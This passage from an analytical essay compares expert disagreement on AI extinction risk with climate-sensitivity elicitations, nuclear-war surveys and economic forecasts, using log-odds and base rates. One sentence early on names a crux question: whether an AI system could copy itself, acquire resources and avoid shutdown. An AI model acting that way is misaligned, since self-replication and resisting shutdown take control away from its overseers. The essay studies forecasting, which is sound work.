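|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Measured in log-odds, it shrank by only 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3.

Even this overstates what the debate achieved. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and these three would probably have seen the same news without joining the project. Only one participant gave a reason closer to an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only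 to correct a typing error.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average.

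The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A survey limited to risks by 2100 records this difference in timing as a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

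### Does a failure to converge show independence?

People who resist two months of pressure to change their minds may not be thinking for themselves, since people tend to defer to those they trust, who are often on their own side. If everyone in each of two camps copied that camp's leader, two months of debate would move neither camp. Two groups of independent thinkers with different priors might not move either, particularly if they already knew each other's arguments. A lack of movement is therefore little help in telling deference from independent thinking. It only counts against the idea that everyone defers to a single consensus.

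The differences within each camp are more informative. After two months, the highest estimate among the sceptics was still 20,000 times the lowest, and the concerned participants' estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, so neither camp was copying one number. Members of each camp could still have influenced one another on whether the risk is small or large. The organisers had also chosen the two groups for their opposing views, so the distance between them is weak evidence of how opinion is distributed in the wider field.

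One finding does suggest that participants gave their own side more weight. Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not simple deference, since a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests that new information has come to light. Still, participants expected to change their views if their peers did, even though the other side had hardly changed their views in two months.

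An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show some forecasters an estimate without an argument and others an argument without an estimate, randomly telling them that it came from their own side or the other. Forecasters would be reasoning independently if they ignored the bare estimates and responded to the arguments regardless of source, even if they ended up agreeing. Those who followed bare estimates from their own side would not be reasoning independently, even if they never moved toward the other side's view.

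## How does the spread compare with expert estimates of climate sensitivity?

Climate scientists, like AI researchers, read the same papers and know each other's estimates. But they also have measurements and an agreed equation, so their estimates show how far apart experts can be when they have direct evidence. They have long argued about *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, which is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The climate scientists Knutti and Hegerl explain that this warming would take from a few decades to centuries, and longer if sensitivity is high. The definition leaves out any further warming from carbon that a hotter planet might release.

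### Three lines of evidence

Scientists can study the processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds. They can also compare the warming since the nineteenth century with its causes, or reconstruct how temperature and carbon dioxide changed in the distant past.

For the historical record, the climate scientist Gerard Roe gives a simple energy budget:

R = H + T/λ

R is the radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system, in watts per square metre. H is the heat going into the oceans, T is the warming so far, and λ is the number of degrees of warming that each extra watt eventually causes. If doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.8 watts, sensitivity is

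S = 3.8 × T/(R − H)

If the world has warmed by 1.2°C, the oceans are absorbing 0.8 watts per square metre and the forcing is 2.3 watts per square metre, sensitivity is 3.0°C. If the forcing is really 1.9 watts, perhaps because polluted air has reflected more sunlight than scientists thought, sensitivity is 4.1°C. If it is 2.7 watts, sensitivity is 2.4°C. Lowering the forcing by 0.4 watts raises sensitivity by 1.1°C, but raising it by the same amount lowers sensitivity by only 0.6°C, which is one reason why high values are harder to rule out than low ones.

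Each line of evidence has its own weakness. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, points out that twentieth-century forcing is still quite uncertain and that clouds are the least understood part of the process evidence. Combining the three lines helps a lot if their errors are unrelated. Suppose someone starts with even odds that sensitivity is above 4.5°C, then finds that each line of evidence is half as likely if that is true as if it is false. Three independent lines reduce the probability to 11%. If all three rest on the same assumption, they count as one, and the probability only falls to 33%.

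### Interviews with climate scientists

Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, reported interviews with 16 scientists, who each gave a probability distribution for climate sensitivity. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US government's climate research programme, describes how such interviews usually work. The interviewer first asks for the highest and lowest plausible values, then suggests a more extreme one and asks how it could come about. If the expert can explain it, the interviewer invites them to widen their range. This discourages experts from settling on a best guess and adjusting it too little. The interviewers usually publish the experts' names but don't link them to particular answers, which reduces peer pressure.

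All but one of the 16 experts broadly agreed about climate sensitivity. But they disagreed far more in their estimates of a closely related quantity, the difference in temperature between the poles and the equator. CCSP notes that scientists had discussed sensitivity widely. The experts may have agreed about it because the evidence was better, or because they all knew the usual answer.

For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists. Their central values for sensitivity averaged close to 3.5°C, with none below 3°C, according to Carbon Commentary's *Are standard estimates of 'climate sensitivity' too low?* (2010). Four of the 14 had also taken part in the 1995 study, and all of them had raised their estimates. The experts disagreed more about how much the world would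 warm between 2000 and 2050 if forcing increased moderately. Their medians ranged from 0.8°C to 1.8°C, and some interquartile ranges didn't overlap.

*Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (Millner, Calel and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 29 experts and got results similar to those from 2010. Both sets of estimates were well above those from 1995.

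### From degrees to probabilities

Each expert in the 2010 study gave a whole distribution for climate sensitivity, and so a probability that it exceeds 4.5°C, which can be compared with an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. MasterResource, a blog critical of the study, lists the four lowest of these probabilities as 7%, 10%, 12% and 15%. The other ten were all above 17%.

The experts' central values roughly limit how high the ten higher answers could be. If we take central values to be medians, an expert whose central value is below 4.5°C gives less than a 50% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The average central value was about 3.5°C and none was below 3°C, so at most four experts can have had a central value of 4.5°C or more, and even four would require the other ten to be almost exactly at 3°C. So at least eleven experts probably gave a probability below 50%, and the middle half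 of the answers ran from about 15% to something under 50%. That is a gap of at most 35 percentage points, or 1.7 in log-odds. The corresponding gap at the Summit on Existential Security was 36 points, or 1.8 in log-odds.

The climate scientists probably disagreed less than this upper limit suggests. Suppose one expert's central value is 3°C, another's is 4°C, and both are equally unsure in proportional terms. If the first gives a 17% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, the second gives about 39%, a difference of 1.1 in log-odds.

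AI safety leaders, who have no base rate or instrument readings, were therefore not much further apart than 14 climate scientists may have been. If the leaders had reasoned independently from comparable starting points, they would probably have disagreed more. The comparison is rough because the climate sample is small and the interviewers pushed experts to consider extreme values, whereas Summit attendees answered a survey.

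The spread in log-odds also depends on how rare the event is. Imagine two experts who both have a central value of 3°C. One sees a two-in-three chance that sensitivity is between 2.2°C and 4.0°C, while the other needs a range of 1.8°C to 4.9°C for the same confidence. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they give these probabilities:

| Sensitivity above | More confident expert | Less confident expert | Gap, log-odds |
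|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 8.8% | 21% | 1.0 |
| 6°C | 1.0% | 8.3% | 2.2 |
| 9°C | 0.013% | 1.4% | 4.7 |

They have the same best guess and differ only in how sure they are, yet their probabilities for 9°C differ by a factor of about 110. Similarly modest differences in confidence could explain some of the wide spread among the XPT's superforecasters, whose median for AI extinction was below 1%. The 4.5°C threshold is a fairer comparison for groups such as the Summit attendees, who typically gave probabilities that were neither tiny nor close to 100%.

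Zickfeld and colleagues also asked about a yes-or-no event. If forcing reached 7 watts per square metre by 2200, how likely would the climate be to undergo a "basic state change" or become committed to one? Thirteen of the 14 experts said at least 50%, and MasterResource reports that nine said more than 80%. The experts seem to agree strongly about something without a modern precedent, though they may have had different changes in mind because the term is vague.

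Even a full probability distribution may not capture what an expert believes. Millner and colleagues offered their 29 experts hypothetical bets on climate sensitivity and on balls drawn from an urn with known contents. An expert who thinks a bet on sensitivity has a 50% chance of winning should be indifferent between that bet and one on drawing a red ball from an urn that is half red. Five of the 29 made choices that no set of probabilities could explain. Such choices were more common among experts who also avoided bets on an urn with unknown contents (three of nine, compared with two of 20), which suggests that they distrusted the probabilities they had given. The sample is too small to prove this. But if probabilities fail to capture some experts' beliefs about one of the most studied quantities in climate science, they probably fail more often for AI.

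### Did the 1979 range act as an anchor?

A committee chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated in 1979 that climate sensitivity was between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, kept this range in its early reports. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, then lowered it back to 1.5°C in 2013.

In 1998, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley argued that the range had become an "anchoring device". Climate science had changed greatly since 1979, but scientists kept the same numbers and adapted what they meant by them. The authors thought the concept's imprecision helped it last, because modellers, other scientists and policymakers could all use the range while understanding it somewhat differently. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* similarly describes climate sensitivity as an unusually stable meeting point between climate models and policy.

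This claim is broader than saying that scientists copied each other. A range can stay the same because nobody wants to reopen a settled question, even if each scientist has private doubts. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) raised a related problem in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had anchored policymakers to the expected outcome and could play down more extreme ones.

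People can keep citing a familiar range after its source has revised it. In 2010, Carbon Commentary still gave the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity as 1.5–4.5°C, three years after the panel had raised the lower end. Individual experts have also been less certain than the consensus. CCSP reports that when researchers asked 24 specialists how strongly airborne particles affect the climate, 13 gave a lower limit clearly below the IPCC's lower limit, and seven gave an upper limit above the IPCC's upper limit.

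The opposing view is that the range survived because the evidence kept supporting it. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler says in Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* that Charney's committee was far too confident, given how much it didn't know. On this account, the evidence improved greatly, but scientists also found more reasons for doubt, so the range stayed about the same. The climate website Skeptical Science adds that the different methods broadly agreed for decades. In 2013, a study led by Alexander Otto differed, with an energy-budget estimate of 2.0°C. The IPCC lowered its range the same year and stopped giving a best estimate, a decision that Pearce (2013) discusses.

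The range's stability fits both accounts, but its changes are more informative. The IPCC raised the lower end and then lowered it again, which a panel that ignored new evidence wouldn't have done. But the lower end returned to exactly 1.5°C, and the upper end stayed at 4.5°C throughout. Climate models provide some evidence against a strong anchor. According to the Met Office's *Global warming unlikely to be small*, the models developed for the IPCC's 2021 report had sensitivities from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. If modellers had adjusted their models to match the familiar range, few would have published a value well above it.

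### How the range narrowed

Some of the disagreement about high values came from the choice of prior. *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) describes work by James Annan and Julia Hargreaves on studies that started by treating every value up to some limit as equally likely. A uniform prior from 0°C to 10°C gives a 55% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C before anyone looks at the evidence. Extending the limit to 20°C raises that to 78%. Annan and Hargreaves put the chance below 5% using priors they considered reasonable, which is lower than the estimate of any of the 14 experts in the 2010 study.

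Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined all three lines of evidence and found a 66% chance that sensitivity is between 2.6°C and 3.9°C. When they varied their assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C. They put the chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C at between 6% and 18%. The four lowest answers from 2010 fall inside this interval, and the other ten are at or above its upper end. If these estimates are right, most of the experts overestimated the risk of high sensitivity, and nobody could have detected this from the spread of their answers.

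In 2021, the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4.0°C, half the width of its 2013 range. In 2010, most experts interviewed by Zickfeld and colleagues expected research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly over the next 20 years.

*The climate ‘crisis’ isn’t what it used to be* (2022) disputes the new range, calling its raised lower bound "very shaky". It relies on the independent scientist Nic Lewis, whose analysis lowers the estimate of sensitivity by about a third, according to *Important new paper challenges IPCC’s claims about climate sensitivity* (2022). Lowering the IPCC's range by a third would give roughly 1.7–2.7°C.

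Recent measurements make the bottom of Lewis's range harder to defend. A post on Skeptical Science points out that the world has already warmed by about 1.5°C and has recently been absorbing more than 1 watt per square metre, although the forcing hasn't yet reached the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide. With these numbers, the energy budget gives a sensitivity above 3.8 × 1.5/2.8, or about 2.0°C. This lower bound is uncertain because both measurements fluctuate. With 1.3°C of warming and 0.7 watts per square metre of heat uptake, it drops to 1.6°C. But each further decade of data will make it more reliable.

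Others estimate a higher sensitivity than the IPCC does. In 2025, James Hansen and colleagues argued for about 4.5°C, partly because they believe that air pollution has hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. More hidden warming would mean a smaller R in the energy budget, and therefore a larger S.

Some very high figures are estimates of *Earth system sensitivity*, which includes slow changes, such as the loss of ice sheets, that equilibrium climate sensitivity leaves out. RealClimate's *Oh my oh Miocene* (2024) discusses a study of a period about 15 million years ago, when the world was roughly 8°C warmer than before industrialisation. If carbon dioxide was at 650 parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialisation, it added about 4.7 watts per square metre of heating. A doubling adds about 3.8, so Earth system sensitivity would be 8/4.7 × 3.8, or 6.5°C, which is still well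 below the study's own result. Someone who gives 6.5°C for Earth system sensitivity can agree with someone who gives 3°C for equilibrium climate sensitivity.

### What carries over to AI

AI researchers also have familiar estimates of their own. The median in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI had changed greatly in between. As with Charney's range, the repetition could mean that people were repeating a respectable answer or that new evidence had pushed their estimates in both directions. The XPT gave its participants earlier expert estimates to read. Interviewers can weaken the influence of such numbers by asking for extreme values first, but experts will still remember them.

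The contrast in the 1995 interviews suggests a way to look for anchoring in estimates of AI risk. If researchers agree much more closely on the overall probability of catastrophe than on the less discussed questions that should determine it, they may be relying on a familiar figure. This would be only a hint, because people can also arrive at similar probabilities from different answers to those questions.

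Two climate scientists who disagree about sensitivity can use the energy budget to check whether they differ over the forcing, the oceans or the clouds, and then measure that part better. All 14 experts in the 2010 study named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future warming, although they disagreed about the next largest. AI has no equivalent of the energy budget. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate about AI, answering one of the best questions the two sides could find would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

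Sensitivity is also a physical property that people can keep measuring, whereas CCSP warns that social and technological factors may change and deserve less confidence. The risk from AI depends partly on what governments and companies do, and their decisions may respond to the estimates themselves. Climate scientists may change their forecasts of warming when governments cut emissions, but they have no reason to change their estimates of sensitivity.

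## How does the spread compare with expert estimates of nuclear war?

Nuclear war is probably the closest comparison to an AI catastrophe. Both depend on human decisions, which may change in response to forecasts, and neither has happened at full scale. But nuclear experts have some evidence that AI experts lack. The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, and several near misses have followed, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If nuclear experts still disagree about as much as AI experts do, a wide spread may be normal for this kind of risk and need no explanation specific to AI.

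Even the evidence from 1945 is of limited use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that Japan didn't know nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of them couldn't have forced it to surrender. In every nuclear crisis since then, both sides have known what the weapons can do.

### Surveys of nuclear experts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects several earlier surveys. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005, US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 79 experts on security and proliferation, whose median probability of a nuclear attack was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. If the risk is the same every year, the ten-year figure implies 2.2% a year, about three times the rate implied by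 the 1997 survey.

No nuclear attack occurred in those ten years, but that is only weak evidence about who was right. Someone who put the risk at 20% gave an 80% chance of no attack, and someone who put it at 2% gave a 98% chance, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2.

Williams and her colleagues published quartiles for their own survey, which, unlike medians, show how far apart the experts were. In 2024 they asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Their experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The table also includes estimates from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

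| Group | Median | Interquartile range | Standard deviation, points | Width of interquartile range, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 18.4 | 3.1 |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1–35% | 24.9 | 4.0 |
| 59 Summit attendees | 25% | 14–50% | 24.2 | 1.8 |

The nuclear experts' interquartile range is half as wide as the Summit's in percentage points but much wider in log-odds. To move from the lower quartile to the upper, a nuclear expert would need evidence that is about 22 times as likely if the war will happen as if it won't. For a Summit attendee, the factor is about six.

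Most of this difference comes from the low answers. In log-odds, the lower quartile is 1.7 below the median for the nuclear experts but only 0.7 below it for the Summit. The upper quartile is 1.5 above the median for the nuclear experts and 1.1 above it for the Summit. At least a quarter of the nuclear experts said 1% or less, while nobody at the Summit said less than 5%. Perhaps AI safety leaders really agree that the risk is substantial, or perhaps people who put it at 1% don't come to such meetings.

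Differences in knowledge alone also don't easily explain the nuclear experts' answers. If people share a prior of 10% and differ only in what they know, their typical spread can be at most 15 points. For that limit to reach 18.4 points, the prior would have to be at least 16%, three times the experts' median. One survey can exceed the limit by chance, and the Summit's may have, but it would be a coincidence if both surveys had.

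Williams and colleagues found little else that explained the disagreement. Experts with long careers gave much the same estimates as newcomers. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was inherently fragile gave a higher median estimate than those who thought it could be robust, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and among superforecasters it was reversed. Some of the spread is probably noise. A third of the experts and superforecasters gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons. For example, someone might say that a catastrophe was less likely if an event happened, and also less likely if it didn't. The survey was long, however, and fewer than 5% of the analysed forecasts had this problem.

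### The same people on both risks

The XPT allows a more direct comparison, because the same people estimated the risk of extinction from AI and from nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports less disagreement overall about nuclear risk than about AI risk.

The 2026 reanalysis of the XPT reached a similar conclusion using a logarithmic scale. The superforecasters' estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction by 2100 formed a single cluster around one in a thousand, apart from one answer of one in a trillion. Their AI estimates were more scattered. The AI experts disagreed about nuclear risk more than the superforecasters did, so people don't necessarily agree more closely about risks outside their own field. The general existential-risk experts gave nuclear estimates similar to those of the nuclear experts.

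Only the nuclear experts disagreed slightly more about nuclear weapons than about AI. There were 14 of them (13 in the institute's own table), too few to show that experts generally disagree most about their own subject. If their log estimates follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.6 times the measured one. The reanalysis gives the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction by 2100 as 3%, whereas the institute gives 0.55%. The reanalysis may have used the wrong set of answers, in which case its comparison of their spreads on nuclear weapons and AI could be wrong too.

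Eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons seem to have narrowed the disagreement only a little. One reason is that forecasters couldn't agree on which past events to count. Most XPT participants who discussed a base rate for nuclear catastrophe said it was zero, because the bombs dropped on Japan killed far fewer than the tenth of humanity that the question required. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which brought the count back to zero. One team wrote that the choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

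A base rate of zero does little to narrow estimates of the risk. Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule of succession, 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe imply a 50% chance of at least one in the next 78. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100 were much lower, at 8% among the nuclear experts and 4% among the superforecasters. Both groups must have relied heavily on other arguments, such as the strength of deterrence, and people can disagree about these no matter how long the world goes without a nuclear catastrophe.

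### From one bomb to extinction

The XPT asked about three levels of nuclear disaster by 2030, of which only the smallest has ever happened.

| Event by 2030 | Nuclear experts, median | Superforecasters, median | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4.5% | 4% | 0.1 |
| nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 1% | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.02% | 0.001% | 3.0 |

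The two groups give nearly the same estimate for a single bomb, but their estimates for extinction differ by a factor of 20. Only four nuclear experts answered the question about a single bomb, so that row is weak evidence. Gaps in log-odds also tend to be larger for rarer events. Still, we would expect this pattern if experience makes estimates converge, because nobody has experience of the steps between a nuclear attack and extinction.

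The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a war. Some participants believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody can test the climate models directly. Several participants noticed that many researchers who study nuclear winter have campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had influenced the research or resulted from it. Critics of AI safety research raise a similar doubt about people who study the danger and also warn the public about it.

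For 2100, the nuclear experts' median for extinction is 7.4 times the superforecasters', but their median for a catastrophe is only twice as high. The remaining factor of 3.7 reflects how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. About two thirds of the gap in log-odds for extinction therefore comes from disagreement about what would happen after a catastrophic war had begun. This split is approximate, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the typical person's view.

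### Estimates built from steps

Some researchers model the risk instead of asking experts for an overall estimate. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk from crises like the Cuban missile crisis by multiplying how often they might begin by the chance of each later stage of escalation. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches in response. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, covers 14 scenarios that differ in, for example, whether a conventional war comes first.

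Historical records can help with some of the inputs to these models, such as the number of false alarms, but other inputs are mostly judgement. Suppose two analysts agree that a serious false alarm occurs during a crisis once every 20 years. One thinks leaders would respond by launching one time in ten, and the other thinks one time in a thousand. Their estimates of the annual risk are 0.5% and 0.005%. The whole difference comes from the chance of a launch, which nobody has observed and which historical records can't settle. In 80 years there would have been about four such alarms, and even the more worried analyst would have put the chance that none of them would lead to a launch at 66%.

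In practice, people also disagree about which events count as near misses, and governments may have kept some of them secret. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear expert, argues that the history of nuclear war is too short to validate any particular model of the risk.

The spread can also come from an early step. In 2022, *Why I think there's a one in six chance of an imminent global nuclear war* put the chance that NATO would respond to Russian nuclear use in Ukraine with a military strike at 80%, and the chance that this would lead to all-out war at 70%. A total of one in six therefore implies about a 30% chance of Russian nuclear use. In the XPT, which ended in October 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate was a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people anywhere by the end of 2024. Someone who accepted the essay's later steps but started from 1.5% would get a total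 of 0.8%. The two starting events aren't identical, since a nuclear strike could kill fewer than 1,000 people, but most of the difference between one in six and 0.8% comes from the first estimate.

### Workshops where nobody shared numbers

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment ran three workshops in 2024 that come close to a test of independent reasoning. The 36 participants included nuclear policy experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. They read about imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis had already killed 25 people. Participants then estimated how likely each crisis was to escalate from one level to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state. They discussed how the escalation might happen, but the organisers told them not to reveal their numbers.

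For one crisis with China, their highest and lowest probabilities of a nuclear attack on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude, and the highest was about one in eleven. In the XPT, the superforecasters' highest and lowest nonzero estimates of AI extinction by 2100 differed by 11 orders of magnitude.

Much of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. There were five steps from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state, so someone who gave each step a 10% chance would get one in 100,000, and someone who gave each 1% would get one in ten billion. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the very smallest estimates probably don't differ meaningfully. Some participants hadn't known what a conditional probability was until that day, and a few still struggled with the exercise after practising. The spread therefore includes a lot of noise, and we shouldn't expect experts who are used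 to probabilities to differ as much.

Even experienced forecasters can disagree enormously, though by less than this. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a person in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million. Scoblic reviewed the forecast and put the risk at about ten times the group's combined estimate, partly because he thought the group was too confident that leaders could control a nuclear war once it began.

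The workshop participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. There were 16 possible routes from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state. If such an attack happened, a participant's estimates implied, on average, a 70–75% chance that it would come by the route they thought most likely. But participants disagreed about which route that was, and for each crisis they were split among five to eight. Most of them had also stressed in the discussions how hard escalation was to predict, which doesn't fit the confidence implied by their estimates. The researchers say it is unclear whether to trust the estimates or the discussions.

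The researchers considered letting participants debate their numbers in future workshops, but warned that some of the resulting agreement might only reflect social pressure.

A newer project shows how a published estimate can hide this kind of disagreement. Hu, Kamel and Story (2025), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, combined forecasts from expert workshops in a network of linked probabilities. They put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3%. It rises to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1% if it doesn't. If China takes control of Taiwan, the chance of such a deployment is 38%, so the chance of a nuclear exchange is

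0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% = 2.0%

In this calculation, the crisis affects the total only by making a deployment more or less likely. Even if two experts disagreed completely about whether China will take Taiwan, their totals would both fall between 1.1% and 3.4%. The total depends most on the estimated probability of an exchange with and without a deployment, and people asked separately could well give very different estimates.

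Hu and colleagues say their 1.3% estimate is consistent with earlier estimates from the Open Nuclear Network and the Forecasting Research Institute. The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Kamel works for the network and worked on the 2024 survey.

### Why do superforecasters give lower estimates?

In the 2024 survey, the nuclear experts' median was five times the superforecasters'. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a similar gap in the XPT for all risks combined, with medians for extinction by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Comparing each field's experts with the superforecasters on their own risk gives these gaps in log-odds:

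| Extinction by | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 2050 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 2100 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

In estimates for 2100, experts and superforecasters differ by almost the same amount on AI risk and nuclear risk. Anyone who attributes the AI experts' higher estimates to something peculiar to AI safety, such as its closeness to the effective altruism movement, therefore also needs to explain the gap on nuclear risk. Nuclear policy is a much older field, and its experts often work for governments, universities and think tanks.

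The similar size of the two gaps doesn't rule out groupthink in AI safety. The gaps could have different causes and be similar by coincidence, and nuclear experts might have a groupthink problem of their own. But other causes could affect both fields. Experts spend their careers thinking about how a disaster could happen, and worried people may be more likely to choose such a career. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, where predicting little change is often right.

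The superforecasters did, however, give some events higher probabilities than the experts did. In the 2024 survey, their median for a country other than Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030 was 5%, while the experts' was 1%. Their median for fighting between Russia and the United States was lower, at 1.8% compared with the experts' 5%. Superforecasters in the XPT also expected more countries to have nuclear weapons than the experts did, but thought the weapons were less likely to be used. The two groups seem to disagree about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is.

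Superforecasters also knew roughly what the experts thought. Everyone in the 2024 survey tried to guess the experts' median estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the superforecasters guessed more accurately than the experts did. They still kept their own median at 1%, so they probably weren't deferring to the experts, though they could have deferred to each other.

The Carnegie workshops are a possible counterexample, because participants' expertise was unrelated to their estimates. But the workshops were too small to detect a gap like the one in the survey. If estimates typically vary by a factor of a thousand in either direction, and ten forecasters are compared with 26 other experts, chance alone would often produce a tenfold difference between the groups' averages. A real fivefold difference would be indistinguishable from chance.

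For dates before 2100, the gap is wider for AI than for nuclear weapons. People disagree about when AI will be capable enough to cause extinction, which matters most for the nearest dates, while nuclear weapons already exist. But the nuclear gap also grows as the date gets closer, from a factor of about 7 for 2100 to 20 for 2030, so uncertainty about when a technology will arrive can't be the whole explanation.

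## How does the spread compare with economic forecasts?

Economists learn every three months whether their forecasts were right, while people who estimate the risk of extinction never find out. The *Survey of Professional Forecasters* has asked forecasters about the US economy every quarter since 1968. Many of them work for banks, consultancies or universities. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which took over the survey from the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research in 1990, publishes each forecaster's answers under a number instead of a name.

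For most of the questions, forecasters estimate a quantity, such as the unemployment rate. For some, they estimate how likely growth, unemployment or inflation is to fall within various ranges. Another question is about the probability of a single event, which the Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* define as real GDP, the country's total output adjusted for inflation, being lower than in the quarter before. Forecasters give this probability for the current quarter and for each of the next four. A single bad quarter isn't necessarily a recession, and according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the survey has no question about the probability of a recession. Each answer is the probability of a stated event at a stated time, as a catastrophe estimate is, so the two can be compared without conversion.

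### How far apart are the economists?

*Outlook Survey Fourth Quarter 1989*, one of the surveys' own reports, called the individual assessments "highly dispersed". The table shows three later surveys, from February 2009 (Philadelphia Fed, 2009), May 2020, and May 2026 (Philadelphia Fed, *Forecasters See Lower Growth in 2026*, 2026). The bank groups the answers into ten-point bands, so the standard deviations are estimates that treat each answer as the midpoint of its band.

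| Survey | Event | Median | Lower and upper quartiles | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | output falls next quarter | 75% | 61–70% and 81–90% | 18 |
| February 2009 | output falls four quarters ahead | 20% | 10% or less and 21–30% | 17 |
| May 2020 | output falls next quarter | 40% | 11–20% and 61–70% | 28 |
| May 2020 | output falls four quarters ahead | 15% | 10% or less and about 20% | 13 |
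| May 2026 | output falls next quarter | 20% | 11–20% and about 30% | 15 |
| May 2026 | output falls four quarters ahead | 23% | 11–20% and 21–30% | 11 |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% and 50% | 24 |

In ordinary times, economists disagree less than AI safety leaders do. In May 2026, 18 of the 24 economists who answered put the probability of a fall in output four quarters ahead between 11% and 30%. Their quartiles were at most 20 points apart, or 1.35 in log-odds, compared with 36 points and 1.8 at the Summit. The survey's average probability of a fall in the next quarter has also been steady, at 24.0% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*, and 25.1% in May 2026.

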